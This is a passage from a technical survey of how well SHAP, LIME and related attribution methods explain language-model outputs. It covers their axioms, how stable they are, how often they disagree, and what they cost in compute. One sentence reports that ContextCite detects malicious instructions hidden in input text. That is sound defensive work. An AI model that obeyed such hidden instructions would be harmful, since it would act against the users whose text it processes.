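All of this applies to transformers, since it depends only on the coalition function. The theory is even less settled for text generators. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) notes that the axioms assume the same input always gives the same output. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended generation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends Baseline Shapley for language models that read financial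 reports by proving that it satisfies further axioms drawn from financial expertise. Those axioms may suit the field, but they don't show that a score predicts what the model would do if the report were different.

### What the averages mean

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that people want explanations for particular purposes, such as finding out what to change to get a better result. A Shapley value averages a feature's effects over many situations, and this average may not match the effect in the situation the person cares about.

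For a linear model with independent features, the average has a clear meaning. If feature $i$ has coefficient $\beta_i$, its score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i])$$

which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves from its average to its current value.

The scores are no longer this clear when features multiply. If a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero, its output is zero on average unless all three are known, so SHAP always divides the output equally. With inputs of 10, 1 and 1, each feature gets 3.33. But raising the first input by 1 adds only 1 to the output, while raising either of the others by 1 adds 10. The equal scores are reasonable if the question is what happens when a feature returns to its average, because the output falls to zero in each case, but they don't help someone choose which input to raise.

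A SHAP score can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ has an output of 2 and a SHAP score of +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output, but 2 is already the maximum.

The scores also depend on how one divides the input into features. Kumar and colleagues show that, with context-based averages, adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others. Something similar can happen in text when the software splits a word into fragments. Suppose it splits "good" into two fragments, and either one is enough to infer the other. "Not" came before "good" in half of the possible orders, but it comes before both fragments in only a third, so its score changes from −2.5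 to $\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-4) = -3$. The fragments get +0.5 each, which doubles the total for "good", although the classifier and the sentence are the same.

None of these examples involves an error in Shapley's formula. Kumar and colleagues accept its use in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation, but reject it as a general measure of importance.

### When irrelevant features get the higher score

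Huang and Marques-Silva take an approach based on logic, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They assume that a measure of importance should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, but SHAP can violate both requirements.

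Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the last row. Feature 1 guarantees the output of 1 by itself, so it is relevant and feature 2 is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are. The Shapley values are

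$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25$$

SHAP gives a score of zero to feature 1, which determines the prediction, and all the credit to feature 2, which is irrelevant to it. This is because SHAP's averages include rows where feature 1 is 0, and feature 2 affects the output in those rows.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get higher scores than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in continuous models and conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The proofs show that such models exist, but not how common they are. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the examples are artificial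 by noting that there are vast numbers of them, but this is little evidence of how often a trained transformer behaves this way.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that a score of zero for one input doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. In $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, the score of $x_1$ is zero at $x_1 = 0.25$ only because the cosine is zero there. To find out whether a feature matters overall, one should check whether its score varies across inputs. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the counterexample, because Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance also concerns a single input.

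The disagreement is about what a score should measure. Someone who knows nothing else about the input should raise their estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25 when they learn that feature 2 is 1, and SHAP gives feature 2 credit for that information. But a user who wants to change this particular prediction needs to know that changing feature 2 won't affect it.

Critics and defenders can both keep Shapley's formula if they change the coalition function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the failures entirely to that function and replaces it with one that equals 1 if the chosen features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, feature 1 in the example scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

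Létoffé and colleagues compared this version with SHAP on small classifiers for tabular data and handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.84 for a decision tree that classified iris flowers, but almost zero for a network that recognised digits. Disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is more useful. The comparison also relied on sampled inputs, so a "guarantee" meant only that no sampled input contradicted it.

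The new coalition function is hard to use on text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ ways to fill just five open positions, too many to check. The strict definition may also suit language poorly. "Terrible" rarely guarantees a negative verdict if the rest of the review can be anything, so most words might count as relevant.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

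Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
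- **The feature can vary continuously near its current value**, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that show either of the behaviours in question within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds for moderately large networks with the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero.

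Suppose the user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Call the proportion of correct answers for rising models the specificity, and the proportion for falling models the sensitivity, each taken for the worst case in its class. Under these conditions, any rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

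For example, if a model has only one feature, the feature's SHAP score is the current output minus the average output. If the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1 and the current value is 0, reflecting the model's graph from left to right changes neither the output at 0 nor the average. The original and reflected models therefore have the same score, even if one rises at 0 and the other falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs of models with the same score exist for any current value, any score and any two behaviours.

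The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. One is *recourse*, as when a loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding *spurious features*, such as a watermark that affects a diagnosis from an X-ray. An ordinary gradient measures the slope at the current input, so it can detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks, none of them transformers, trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

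The theorem doesn't directly cover SHAP on text, where each word is either present or removed. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features, but only if they have more than a few possible values. The same ambiguity can still arise with deletions. Consider two classifiers that both give log odds of 0 for the empty text:

| | Original classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
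| Log odds for "not" | −1 | −2.5 |
| Log odds for "good" | +2 | +0.5 |
| Log odds for "not good" | −2 | −2 |
| SHAP scores for "not" and "good" | −2.5, +0.5 | −2.5, +0.5 |
| Effect of deleting "good" from "not good" | **+1** | **−0.5** |

The scores are identical, but deleting "good" has opposite effects. This calculation holds for any model with these outputs, including a transformer.

Knowing more about the model can make SHAP scores useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can fit any sample of data points and still produce the required SHAP scores. It is informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.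 Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around an input. However, their results concern tabular data, and nobody can describe a large language model as shallow in this sense.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The argument relies on models that fit the data but rank the features differently, so it doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for a single trained transformer.

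### Asking a narrower question

SHAP can reliably answer some questions if they are narrow enough. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature isn't always safe to drop when its scores are zero across the whole dataset, because the model may still depend on it. Such cases disappear if one also computes scores for new combinations of the dataset's feature values, but in text that would mean scoring sentences assembled from unrelated texts.

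Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the attribution and testing the behaviour directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can change it at random $n$ times and check whether the output ever moves by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the changes are no larger than $\delta$, and the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

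$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough to detect an effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect more than 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

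Direct testing also works on transformers, although the formula's guarantee doesn't cover word changes and $L$ is rarely known for a large model. Two runs, one with the word "not" and one without, show whether deleting it changes the verdict. Searching for any rewording that would change the verdict takes many more runs, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists.

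## Do repeated runs, rewordings and different methods agree?

Running LIME twice on the same sentence can produce different scores. The scores can also change when someone rewords the sentence, when a language model gives a new answer to the same prompt, or when a user switches from LIME to SHAP. These changes have separate causes. Using more perturbations reduces the differences between repeated LIME runs, but it doesn't reduce the other changes.

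### Random perturbations

LIME fits its scores to randomly chosen perturbations, so the scores contain some noise. As the number of perturbations grows, they settle. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the values they approach. Let $f$ be the model's output for a random perturbation and $\pi$ the weight of that perturbation, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the perturbation keeps word $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $E$ for the average over all perturbations, the score of word $j$ approaches

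$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c}\Big(\sigma_1 E[\pi f] + \sigma_2 E[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} E[\pi z_k f]\Big)$$

The constants $c$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of distinct words and on $\nu$, the width of the neighbourhood. Roughly, a word scores high if the model's output tends to be higher when that word is present than when other words are.

For simple models, these limits make sense. If a model outputs 1 whenever a text contains "food" and 0 otherwise, the limit is exactly 1 for "food" and 0 for every other word. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a linear model, and the scores closely matched the calculated values.

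The number of perturbations needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model. The theorem's guarantee is too conservative for estimating how many perturbations a user needs in practice. For a text of 30 distinct words at the default width, its constants multiply to more than $10^{80}$, whereas LIME uses 5,000 perturbations by default.

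LIME's explanations of transformers still vary noticeably between runs at around 5,000 perturbations. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers, using 4,500 perturbations for film reviews, which averaged 230 tokens. When they reran LIME on an unchanged review, only 82 to 83 per cent of the top five words stayed in the top five. The explanations became more stable with more perturbations, and longer texts needed more of them.

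Even with unlimited perturbations, the scores depend on the width $\nu$, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one review, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2.

The "not good" classifier, with its interaction of −3 between the two words, shows how this can happen. Suppose the two words stand in a long review whose other words have no effect, and LIME explains the log odds. In the limit, each word gets its own effect (−1 for "not", +2 for "good") plus a fraction $m$ of the −3, so "good" gets $2 - 3m$. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give

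$$m = \frac{\alpha_2 - \alpha_3}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}, \qquad \alpha_p = E[\pi z_1 \cdots z_p]$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the average weight of a perturbation, counting only those that keep $p$ particular words. In a narrow neighbourhood, the perturbations that count are nearly complete texts. "Not" is then almost always there when LIME removes "good", so "good" takes nearly all the blame for the interaction.

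| Width $\nu$ | $m$ | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.63 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| very wide | 0.50 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

These numbers contain no sampling error. A slightly narrower neighbourhood would make the score for "good" negative even without noise. A user who reran LIME at the default width would see the score vary around +0.1, and might attribute a change of sign to noise alone.

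### Small changes of wording

Burger and colleagues also tested whether rewording a text could change its explanation while the predicted label stayed the same. They replaced a few words with close synonyms, chosen to change the explanation as much as possible, and left the highest-scored words alone. In a description of a patient's symptoms, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". In the explanation's ranking, "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh, although the classifier's diagnosis didn't change.

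The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top for BERT. It compares the top five words for film reviews, the top three for symptom descriptions and the top two for short texts from a gender-bias dataset.

| Texts | Same text, LIME rerun | Random synonyms | Synonyms chosen to move the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptom descriptions | 85% | 80% | 74% |
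| Gender-bias texts | 87% | 75% | 71% |

The rewordings clearly had an effect, but the right comparison is with the first column, because 17 points of the 28-point loss for film reviews occur without any rewording. The rewritten texts were also less natural. The film reviews were about twice as hard for GPT-2 to predict after the changes, so some of them may have been unusual inputs for the classifier too.

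A more basic objection is that the classifier may have relied on different words after the rewording, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With two possible labels, a model that guessed at random would repeat its earlier answer half the time.

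To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues built a classifier in two stages. The first stage selects about a fifth of the words in a sentence, and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone, so the words it used are known. They then searched for rewordings that kept the label but changed the selection. For 31.8 per cent of film-review sentences, they found a rewording that replaced up to 10 per cent of the words and whose selection had no words in common with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. With up to 20 per cent replaced, the figure was 50.5 per cent.

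This classifier has to make an all-or-nothing choice of words. An ordinary BERT classifier reads the whole sentence and may not shift so abruptly, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME was right about "joint". One could check this directly by deleting "joint" from both versions of the text and comparing how much the classifier's output changes. If the effect is the same in both, the classifier probably used the word the same way each time, even though LIME ranked it differently.

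The same caution applies to comparisons between copies of a model, because equally accurate models can rely on different words, and their different explanations may each be right for their own model. *The Attribution Impossibility* made ten variants of a transformer through small random changes to its weights. Their attention-based rankings of the words in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.637. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared sets of 100 classifiers that all reached 100 per cent test accuracy. Their explanations were almost identical on a task that a single word decided, and slightly less similar when the words in the training texts were shuffled.

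### Language models that sample their answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. This doesn't matter if the explanation software can read the probability of a fixed answer. But if it has to calculate a score from the text of the answer, the coalition function can give different values for the same set of words.

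Naudot and colleagues examined which of Shapley's axioms still hold in that case. Efficiency, which fixes the total of the scores, is the first to fail. Shapley's formula adds and subtracts most outputs several times, and efficiency depends on these terms cancelling out. In the "not good" example, the output for "not" alone is added in the score of "not" and subtracted in the score of "good". If the model gives −1 the first time and −1.4 the second, the scores become −2.5 and +0.7, which add up to −1.8 instead of −2.

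Naudot and colleagues compared four designs. The first generates a new answer every time the Shapley formula needs an output. The second stores the first answer for each set of words and reuses it. The third uses a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt, then averages the results. The fourth and simplest leaves out one part at a time.

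| Design | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leaving out one part at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for new answers are weaker guarantees than they seem. With random answers, adding a word nearly always changes the output a little, even if the word doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The null player axiom then doesn't apply, and an irrelevant word gets a score made up of noise. Two interchangeable words can get different scores for the same reason.

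Storing the answers restores all three axioms and saves model runs, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. The scores describe only one set of answers, and another set would give different scores. Averaging several answers for each set of words reduces the noise, but the scores still won't add up exactly unless the averages are stored too.

Naudot and colleagues tried the designs on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Their coalition function was the similarity between each answer and the answer for the full list. Using stored answers gave results that were most consistently close to those from new answers, while leaving out one symptom at a time was more variable. But the scores they compared against were themselves random, so the test can't show which design came closest to the model's average behaviour.

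### Methods that give different scores

Leaving out one word at a time is also a common way to explain ordinary classifiers. For "not good", removing "not" raises the log odds from −2 to +2, so "not" gets a score of −4. Removing "good" raises them from −2 to −1, so "good" gets −1. The Shapley value of "good" is +0.5. Both numbers for "good" come from the same classifier, without sampling or rounding, yet they differ on whether the word counts for or against a positive verdict.

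People who use these methods often find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but mostly didn't mind different numbers, because the methods use different scales.

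Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on a classifier that sorts news texts by topic. They looked at each method's 11 highest-scored words, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of these words had the same rank in both lists. Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because they had increased the number of perturbations until the scores stopped changing significantly. However, the classifier was an LSTM, not a transformer.

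Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared the two architectures directly. They applied LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP to an LSTM and to DistilBERT. For each pair of methods they calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two methods rank the words identically, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Excluding pairs in which one method builds on the other, the average $\tau$ was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. A value of 0.11 means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 55 per cent of the time, hardly more often than chance. Between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, neither of which uses random perturbations, $\tau$ on DistilBERT was only 0.05 to 0.22, depending on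 the dataset.

Correlations over whole texts can exaggerate how much methods disagree, because most words in a sentence hardly matter and their ranking is close to arbitrary. In one film review discussed in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), nearly all methods highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. But agreement was also low in Krishna and colleagues' top-11 lists, so unimportant words aren't the whole explanation, at least for an LSTM.

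Later comparisons also found little agreement. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions, and the two methods ranked the same one first only about a fifth of the time. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that, for a news summariser, LIME agreed less with the other methods than they did with each other. For Krishna and colleagues' news classifier, LIME had agreed with the others better than KernelSHAP did, so the method that agrees least with the rest is not always the same one.

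### What a disagreement can show

Neely and colleagues argue that disagreement between these methods doesn't show that most of them are wrong, because that conclusion assumes there is one ideal ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for example, there may be no correct answer about which matters more.

In "not good", the score of −1 for "good" measures the word's effect in this sentence, while the score of +0.5 also includes its effect on an empty text. Both are correct, but because they measure different things, comparing them can't reveal an error in either.

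Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this reasoning to eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and leaving out one part at a time. They show that each method fits a linear model to the complex model, but over a different neighbourhood of inputs or with a different measure of error. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if a linear explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any single linear model could achieve over all inputs. If the complex model is linear, $d$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

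Disagreement between methods can therefore carry information about the model, if the methods are otherwise comparable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts, and then comparing their coalition functions. If one method deletes words and the other replaces them with mask tokens, they may disagree for that reason alone. For an additive model, a word's Shapley value equals the effect of leaving it out. If both scores are calculated exactly from the same coalition function, any difference between them must therefore come from interactions. For "good", the difference is 1.5, half the size of its interaction with "not".

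Disagreement sometimes exposes an error. The two SHAP approximations that Neely and colleagues tested had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other on DistilBERT. A given coalition function has only one set of Shapley values, so at most one of the approximations can have ranked the words nearly as the exact values would. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because if LIME and SHAP both use mask tokens and the classifier handles those tokens badly, both methods can produce the same misleading scores.

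A user can settle many disagreements by deciding what the explanation is for. To find out what deleting a word would do, for instance, they can use the leave-one-out score. Krishna and colleagues found that people rarely choose this way. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. Participants commonly picked a method because of its theory or publication date, because its result matched their intuition, or because they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

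## What do LIME and SHAP cost on a large language model?

More perturbations make LIME's scores more stable and bring KernelSHAP's estimates closer to the exact Shapley values. But each perturbation requires another run of the model, and running a large language model on a long prompt takes a lot of compute. In practice, the available compute often determines how precise the scores are, or leads people to explain something simpler than they had intended.

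### Counting the work

Exact Shapley values require $2^n$ model outputs for $n$ input parts. The million or so for 20 words become about $10^{301}$ for 1,000.

By a common rule of thumb, used in *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), a model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations for each token it reads in a single run. The number of tokens is therefore a fair measure of the work. The approximate totals below are for a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences.

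| Method | Model runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | equivalent to 2,000 |
| Leaving out each sentence in turn | 50 | 49,000 |
| Leaving out each token in turn | 1,000 | 1 million |
| LIME, 5,000 perturbations, words deleted | 5,000 | 2.5 million |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, 5,000 perturbations, mask tokens | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 passages, text deleted | 1,048,576 | 524 million |

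Running 5,000 masked copies takes about 2,500 times as much compute as calculating a gradient, because one backward pass gives the scores of all tokens at once. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would still take only a fiftieth as much compute as the masked copies. But gradient methods need access to the model's weights, and a plain gradient may differ greatly from the effect of removing a word.

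### Scoring an old answer or generating a new one

The table leaves out the tokens in the model's answer. Suppose the answer is 300 tokens long. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can append the answer to each perturbed prompt and run the model once, which adds 300 tokens to each run. A single pass is enough because a text generator computes next-token probabilities at every position, including those for each answer token. The logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole answer.

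If the model's output probabilities aren't available, the software has to generate a new answer for every perturbation and compare it with the original answer. As *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains, a model processes its prompt in one pass but generates its output one token at a time. With 5,000 perturbations, 300-token answers take 1.5 million generation steps. Models that produce long reasoning before they answer need many more.

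*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) lists the price of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the answer costs a thirtieth of a cent, and explaining it with 5,000 masked prompts and newly generated answers would cost $1.65.

The two procedures also measure different things. The probability of a fixed answer can fall because the model now assigns a higher probability to another wording of the same content. Generating new answers avoids this problem but requires judging how similar two texts are, usually with a second model that also makes mistakes.

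### Two hundred samples for a hundred adjectives

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 common adjectives in an instruction affect a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The study covered five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. For each of 285 questions, Malmqvist sampled 200 subsets of the adjectives, put each subset into the prompt, and recorded whether the model answered correctly. This took 57,000 calls per model, and two follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1,425,000.

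Even so, each regression had only about two observations for every score it had to estimate. Suppose no adjective has any effect, and the model gets a question right half the time for unrelated reasons. If each adjective appears in half of the prompts, the standard error of its score in an ordinary regression is about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{200-100}} = 0.1$$

or ten percentage points of accuracy. Averaging over 285 such questions reduces the error to about 0.6 points. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no noise, so the real error is probably smaller.

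Malmqvist, however, ranked the adjectives by their average *absolute* score. Positive and negative errors then can't cancel, so an adjective with no effect would still score about 0.08 in this example. This may be why the ranking for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, is so flat. Its ten most influential adjectives account for 13 per cent of the total, compared with 10 per cent if all 100 adjectives were equally influential. For Llama 3 70B the figure is 29 per cent, which looks more like a real difference between words.

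Malmqvist acknowledges the scores of mid-ranking adjectives are noisy. On a second set of questions, the rankings for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B had almost no correlation with the first (0.002 and 0.019). Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but noise alone would produce the same result, especially as the second set had only 50 questions. The rankings for o3 and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.44, so the rankings aren't pure noise for every model. Scoring the same questions again with newly sampled subsets would show how repeatable each ranking is. The published code also includes an optional script for correcting scores above 1,000, although an exact Shapley value for a right-or-wrong outcome always lies between −1 and 1.

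About four-fifths of the calls went into the follow-up experiments, which studied five adjectives per model with 100 sampled subsets at a time. Five adjectives have only 32 subsets. Running each subset once per question and prompt template would have given exact Shapley values for those answers, along with the interactions, with about an eighth of the follow-up calls. The repeated calls did average out some of the randomness in the models' answers.

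### Scoring larger pieces of text

The most effective way to reduce the computation is to divide the prompt into fewer parts. In one example, *Shapley in Context* divides a sentence about a company's earnings into three hand-chosen phrases, so exact Shapley values require only eight outputs. For long prompts, whole sentences are a natural unit. Deleting one usually leaves grammatical text, which reduces the problem of strange inputs. But an explanation that scores whole sentences can't show that the model overlooked the "not" in one of them, and dividing the prompt differently would give different scores.

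A language model can also choose which parts of the input to score. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes a method for finding which phrases in a question make the answer uncertain. One model finds the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible clarifications of each. "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" has two such phrases with two clarifications each, so only four fully clarified questions need answers. The method averages these answers to calculate the results for partly clarified questions, without further calls. But a phrase that the first model misses gets no score.

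Liu and colleagues' method removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the paragraphs whose removal has the largest effects, and then removes single sentences from the shortened text. If it keeps two of ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences, it needs 10 runs on the full text and 20 on a fifth of it, which equals 14 full runs instead of 100. On questions that required facts from several articles, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The method can fail when two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one changes little and it may discard both.

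### Reusing earlier computation

In a text generator, a token's key and value vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the software stores these vectors, it can reuse them for any prompt that begins with the same text. To test a 100-sentence prompt without sentence 40, it only has to process sentences 41 to 100. When each sentence is removed in turn, this halves the total work in theory, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

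This helps much less with LIME and KernelSHAP, because their perturbations remove parts at random. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being kept, two perturbations differ at the first sentence half the time. BERT can't use the shortcut at all, because its representation of each token also depends on later tokens.

Some systems reuse stored vectors even after the preceding text has changed. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that this reduces quality and calls for repair methods. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, found that reuse mostly preserved the quality of summaries and of answers about a single document, but worked poorly when a question required combining documents. Even when the answers stay good, reuse can distort an explanation. If the model computed the vectors for sentence 41 while sentence 40 was present, they may still carry information from sentence 40. The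 model could then answer correctly after sentence 40 is "removed", and sentence 40 would get too low a score.

Software can also store complete outputs and reuse them. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that the running time then depends on the number of *different* subsets, while the estimate stays the same. In the disease-naming task that Naudot and colleagues used, a list of ten symptoms takes 10,240 calls if the program generates a new answer every time, and 1,024 if it stores them. Their sliding window needs at most 64 calls if it covers three neighbouring symptoms at a time, but it never tests what happens when two distant symptoms are both absent.

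Running a smaller model saves even more computation. Liu and colleagues took answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how removing sentences changed the probability that smaller Llama models gave to those answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and the 1-billion-parameter model's had a correlation of 0.88. Combined with the other shortcuts, this made the calculation more than 300 times faster. However, the fast versions agreed better with the sentences that people had marked as relevant than with the large model's scores. A small model can find the passage that any competent reader would use, but it may miss unusual ways in which the large model uses the text.

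### Assuming that few sentences matter

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by assuming that most of the text is irrelevant to any given statement in the answer. It works like LIME, but it deletes whole sentences, each with a 50% chance, and weights all the perturbations equally. Its additive model predicts the log odds that the language model generates the original statement.

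ContextCite differs from LIME mainly in how it penalizes the sentences' coefficients $w_j$. LIME penalizes their squares, which makes them smaller but rarely zero. ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes their absolute values, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, and sets many of them to exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, the regression can often find them with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences accounted for most of the answer, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects.

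Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs it matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leaving out one sentence at a time, and more runs improved it. Attention came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3 mini. When a malicious instruction hidden in a text had changed the answer, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time. These cases are easy, though, because a single sentence determines the output.

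The assumption that only a few sentences matter is weaker for a summary that draws a little from every paragraph, where the penalty may set small but real effects to zero. When a text repeats itself, random deletions work better than leaving out one sentence at a time. Suppose the log odds of an answer are 10 if at least one of two sentences is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone has no effect, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. A LASSO fit with a small penalty would give each nearly 5.

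Liu and colleagues report that their shortcuts are as faithful as ContextCite with far less computation. But they measured faithfulness by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, which their shortcuts were designed to approximate. ContextCite aims to predict the effects of random deletions, and in this example a correct prediction would lower its measured faithfulness.

### Training a network to predict the scores

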